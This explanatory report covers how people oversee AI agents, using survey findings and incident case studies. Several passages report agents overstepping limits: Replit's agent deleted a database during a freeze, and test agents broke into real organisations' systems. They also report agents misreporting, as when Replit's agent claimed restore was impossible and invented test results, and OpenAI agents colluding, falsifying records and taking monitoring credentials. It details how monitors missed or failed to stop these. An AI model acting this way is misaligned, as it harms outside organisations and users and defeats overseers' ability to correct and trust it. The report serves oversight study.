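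Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that users still oversee agents as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked this way from the start.

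Interruptions are also a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, where 65% step in when an agent misunderstands the task, compared with 34% when it is about to run a risky command. A user watching for mistakes in the code could easily miss the agent reading a file it shouldn't.

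Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing how developers review code with how they approve actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. Only 20% of all the developers said they log or audit what their agents do.

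Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could otherwise have explained it, since heavier users hear about more incidents. Training staff about incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review agents' actions closely.

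Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve, without careful review, four kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving approvers something specific to check may help. For the quarterly report, the approval screen could list the recipients and highlight any address that was not on last quarter's list.

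The study also shows how unreliable raw survey data can be. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and one because it contained the phrase "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests a language model wrote it. Many online surveys have the same problem, so buyers should ask how a vendor screened its survey answers.

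Anthropic also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, where a model reviews the actions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, a model grading the sessions found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

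### Oversight in other kinds of work

Coding is easier to supervise than most work because people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic looked at a wider range of work by having Claude classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, about half of them in software engineering. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, which is an upper limit because it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

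People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to notice. A person may have checked some of the apparently unsupervised calls later, outside Anthropic's view.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports reserving human approval for those actions, but a company whose agents take a million actions a month would still have about 8,000 to review. At three minutes each, that would take 400 hours a month, or the work of two or three people.

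Companies can also limit how many steps an agent takes before a person checks it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and studied 20 systems through interviews. Among the systems in production or pilot use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on human judgement to evaluate the results.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. The first comes from 60 responses and the second from 31, so even if the sample were random, the true value of the second could be anywhere from under 60% to nearly 90%. The sample wasn't random, since many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. The data are from April to November 2025, and agents can now work for much longer than they could then. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how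 common each practice is.

The interviews are more useful because they show how working teams keep agents under control. Sixteen of the 20 systems followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. One team's agent investigated faults in live software but could only write reports for engineers, who made any changes themselves. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones would have broken their workflows.

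Every team that used a language model to judge its agent's answers also used human review. Some had experts review the answers the judge rated with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it rated with high confidence, to catch the judge's mistakes there too.

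## Incidents and what the records revealed

Surveys show that many companies have had trouble with agents, but rarely record what went wrong. More detail is public about six incidents from 2025 and 2026. For most of them, we can work out what the agent or gateway was allowed to do, who noticed the problem, what the records could prove and which control would have prevented it.

### Replit, Amazon and Meta: no check before a risky step

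In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building applications. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the live software. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's permissions still allowed it to delete data.

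Lemkin discovered the loss himself, probably within a day. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the database, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the restore function did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent either had made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. The agent had also reportedly invented test results. Lemkin therefore couldn't rely on its statements to learn what it had done or whether anyone could undo it, and had to check the database directly.

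Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation would have prevented the loss, while a monitor that couldn't block commands could only have reported it sooner.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In mid-December 2025, a tool that helps AWS customers track their spending went down in one region. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Standard says the Financial Times also reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and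 that no customers had asked about the interruption.

Both accounts can be true. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and an agent working under that role could have chosen a destructive step that a narrower role would have blocked. If Kiro used the engineer's role, the logs might not distinguish its actions from the engineer's. Even with complete logs, whether to call this a user error or an AI error is a matter of judgement.

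Amazon never released its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The outage lasted 13 hours, but the public accounts don't establish who noticed the fault or how quickly. A role with narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage. A second person's approval might have too, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that AWS made this mandatory only afterwards.

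In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer without permission. Another employee followed its advice and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees without authorisation. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

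A monitor that watched only the agent would have recorded a forum post but missed the employee's change that caused the exposure, so investigators needed records of both to connect them. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". Meta also said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the access, which is reassuring only if the affected systems log every time someone reads data.

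Requiring approval for the agent's posts would have stopped the Meta incident, but an engineer could get the same bad advice in a private chat. Amazon described a similar incident in its retail business, where an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second review of any change that widens access to data would have been the better control at Meta, because it works wherever the advice comes from.

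### Anthropic: records that nobody read in time

Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities in exercises with invented targets. In some of these exercises, built by the outside firm Irregular, a model had to find a secret on another machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. Because of a configuration error, the models could reach the internet, and in four incidents Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most worrying incident, a model published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

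Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found the first three incidents. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found them the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The repository's own security systems had removed the harmful software after about an hour, but nobody traced it back to Anthropic as a result.

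The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for outside investigators, Anthropic found the missing batch, which contained a fourth incident from January. A company can therefore have a complete record of an incident and still miss it if its search leaves out part of the archive. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe.

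Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that checked once an hour would have had many chances to raise an alarm. But the simplest control was to test every route to the internet before starting. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The transcripts showed the models' actions but not their beliefs. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that assessment in September, after researchers reran the most serious case from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased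 towards continuing the task.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor reviews transcripts after a run, and another, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, can block an action before it happens.

| Model in the incident | Review after the run | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning | 66% |
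| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm | 7% |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the first monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, whereas the internal research model's reasoning revealed the attack. A company that can see its agents' reasoning should therefore run such a monitor both with and without access to that reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, although this will produce more false alarms. Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and Anthropic had told the reviewer not to block such exercises.

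### OpenAI: an alert that did not stop the run

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

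OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to agents but decide that the test doesn't need to stop.
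- **5 July:** After the agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected service and resumes testing.
- **11 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion.

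This is the closest public example of a monitor that detected a problem but could not act on it. The tool only raised an alert, and the people who could have stopped the test decided not to. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using one in May. OpenAI's final realisation came partly by chance. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

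OpenAI has since promised tighter network restrictions, more monitoring and alerts to staff within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. Effective isolation would have prevented the attack. Faster alerts would help less, because on 27 June the staff had an alert and misjudged it. If a rule had required any test with forbidden internet access to stop until someone explained the access, staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it, and the tests could have ended in May.

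In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record. The agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Investigators of such a case need network and server logs that the agents can't change. They also have to compare runs, because a trace normally links only the agents that developers meant to work together. Someone who read only one of these transcripts could have seen an agent cheating on its test without realising that hundreds of other agents were helping.

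### LiteLLM: when the gateway fails

Because agents' calls to models pass through a gateway, a fault there can affect every agent at once. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many teams run themselves to reach models from several suppliers. It applies budgets, keeps logs and holds the suppliers' keys. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out that these are the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

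Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. The first two versions appeared on 24 March and could steal passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. According to the security firm Integrity360, outside researchers discovered the attack about 70 minutes after the first upload, when a flaw in the malicious code crashed their system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the public repository quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's timing implies three hours. A company checking whether it was affected should use the longer window.

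OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) is an AI-generated summary, so it is only weak evidence for the number in its title. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe in March because the image specified exact versions of the software it relied on.

The second attack, on 21 October, was harder to avoid. LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, so a valid signature was no protection, and this time the ready-made images were affected too. The version was available from the main repository for an hour and 44 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded 49,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of affected companies was probably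 much smaller.

LiteLLM could have prevented the October attack by revoking a key that it had accidentally published in May. It noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file, but left the key active. Customers could have avoided both attacks by waiting a few days before installing each new version, although this would also delay security fixes.

A gateway's record of model calls would probably not reveal this kind of theft, because the malicious code took credentials from the whole machine and sent them elsewhere. Network logs could show that data had left, but they might not show which keys the attackers had, because the code encrypted the data. LiteLLM therefore told affected customers in March to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. A quick response also matters, because the October attackers were trying stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of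 the upload.

Gateways also fail without an attacker. LiteLLM has published an unusually frank list of its own incidents, including these:

- In March, it found that a custom guardrail could cause the gateway to copy secret keys into its logs and traces, where anyone with access to the traces could read them. LiteLLM lists the duration as unknown.
- In July, an error stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input when it ran through the gateway to Amazon's cloud. Some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled, but every request still succeeded.
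- In September, one customer's gateway repeatedly ran out of memory and returned thousands of errors, after a model supplier and a database failed at the same time.

A company therefore has to decide in advance what its agents should do when the gateway fails. If they stop, a gateway fault becomes an outage for the whole company. If they call the models directly, they keep working without budgets, checks or a central record. Work on the quarterly report can wait, but a customer-service assistant might need a direct connection that only lets it answer questions. The company can limit the damage from a theft of the gateway's keys by setting spending limits on them and sending the gateway's logs to a separate system.

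### How long detection took

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March attack | Outside researchers whose system crashed | About 70 minutes |
| Replit | The user who lost the data | Probably less than a day |
| LiteLLM, July cost error | Customers with falling cache rates and rising bills | Up to six days |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
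| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months |
| Anthropic, January incident | Anthropic, while preparing files for investigators | About seven months |

These cases are too few and too different for an average to mean much. But people noticed quickly when something visibly failed, such as when a database went missing or a machine crashed, and slowly when everything appeared to work, as it does when a quarterly report goes to the wrong address. Faults like that don't cause an outage that would prompt someone to look, so a company needs a check for the specific problem.

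In most of these cases, the first person to notice the problem was also outside the company whose system was at fault, so it is worth giving customers and other outsiders an easy way to report odd behaviour by a company's agents.

### What public incidents leave out

Companies choose which incidents to disclose. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, and Anthropic started its search only because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. The two organisations Anthropic first contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, which might never have been discovered without that search. Similar incidents at less open companies may still be unknown.

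Companies also describe their own failures, and their accounts change. Amazon called the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Anthropic revised its main conclusion within two months. Outside investigators help, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes 27 June, so the explanation of why staff let the test continue that day comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important without a note.

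Incidents that a control prevented seldom become public. Suppose a company's reviewers stop 99 of 100 dangerous changes and the one they miss causes an outage. The public learns only about the outage, so the review process looks like a failure. Published incidents can show how a control fails, but to learn how often the control works, a company also has to count the actions it blocks.
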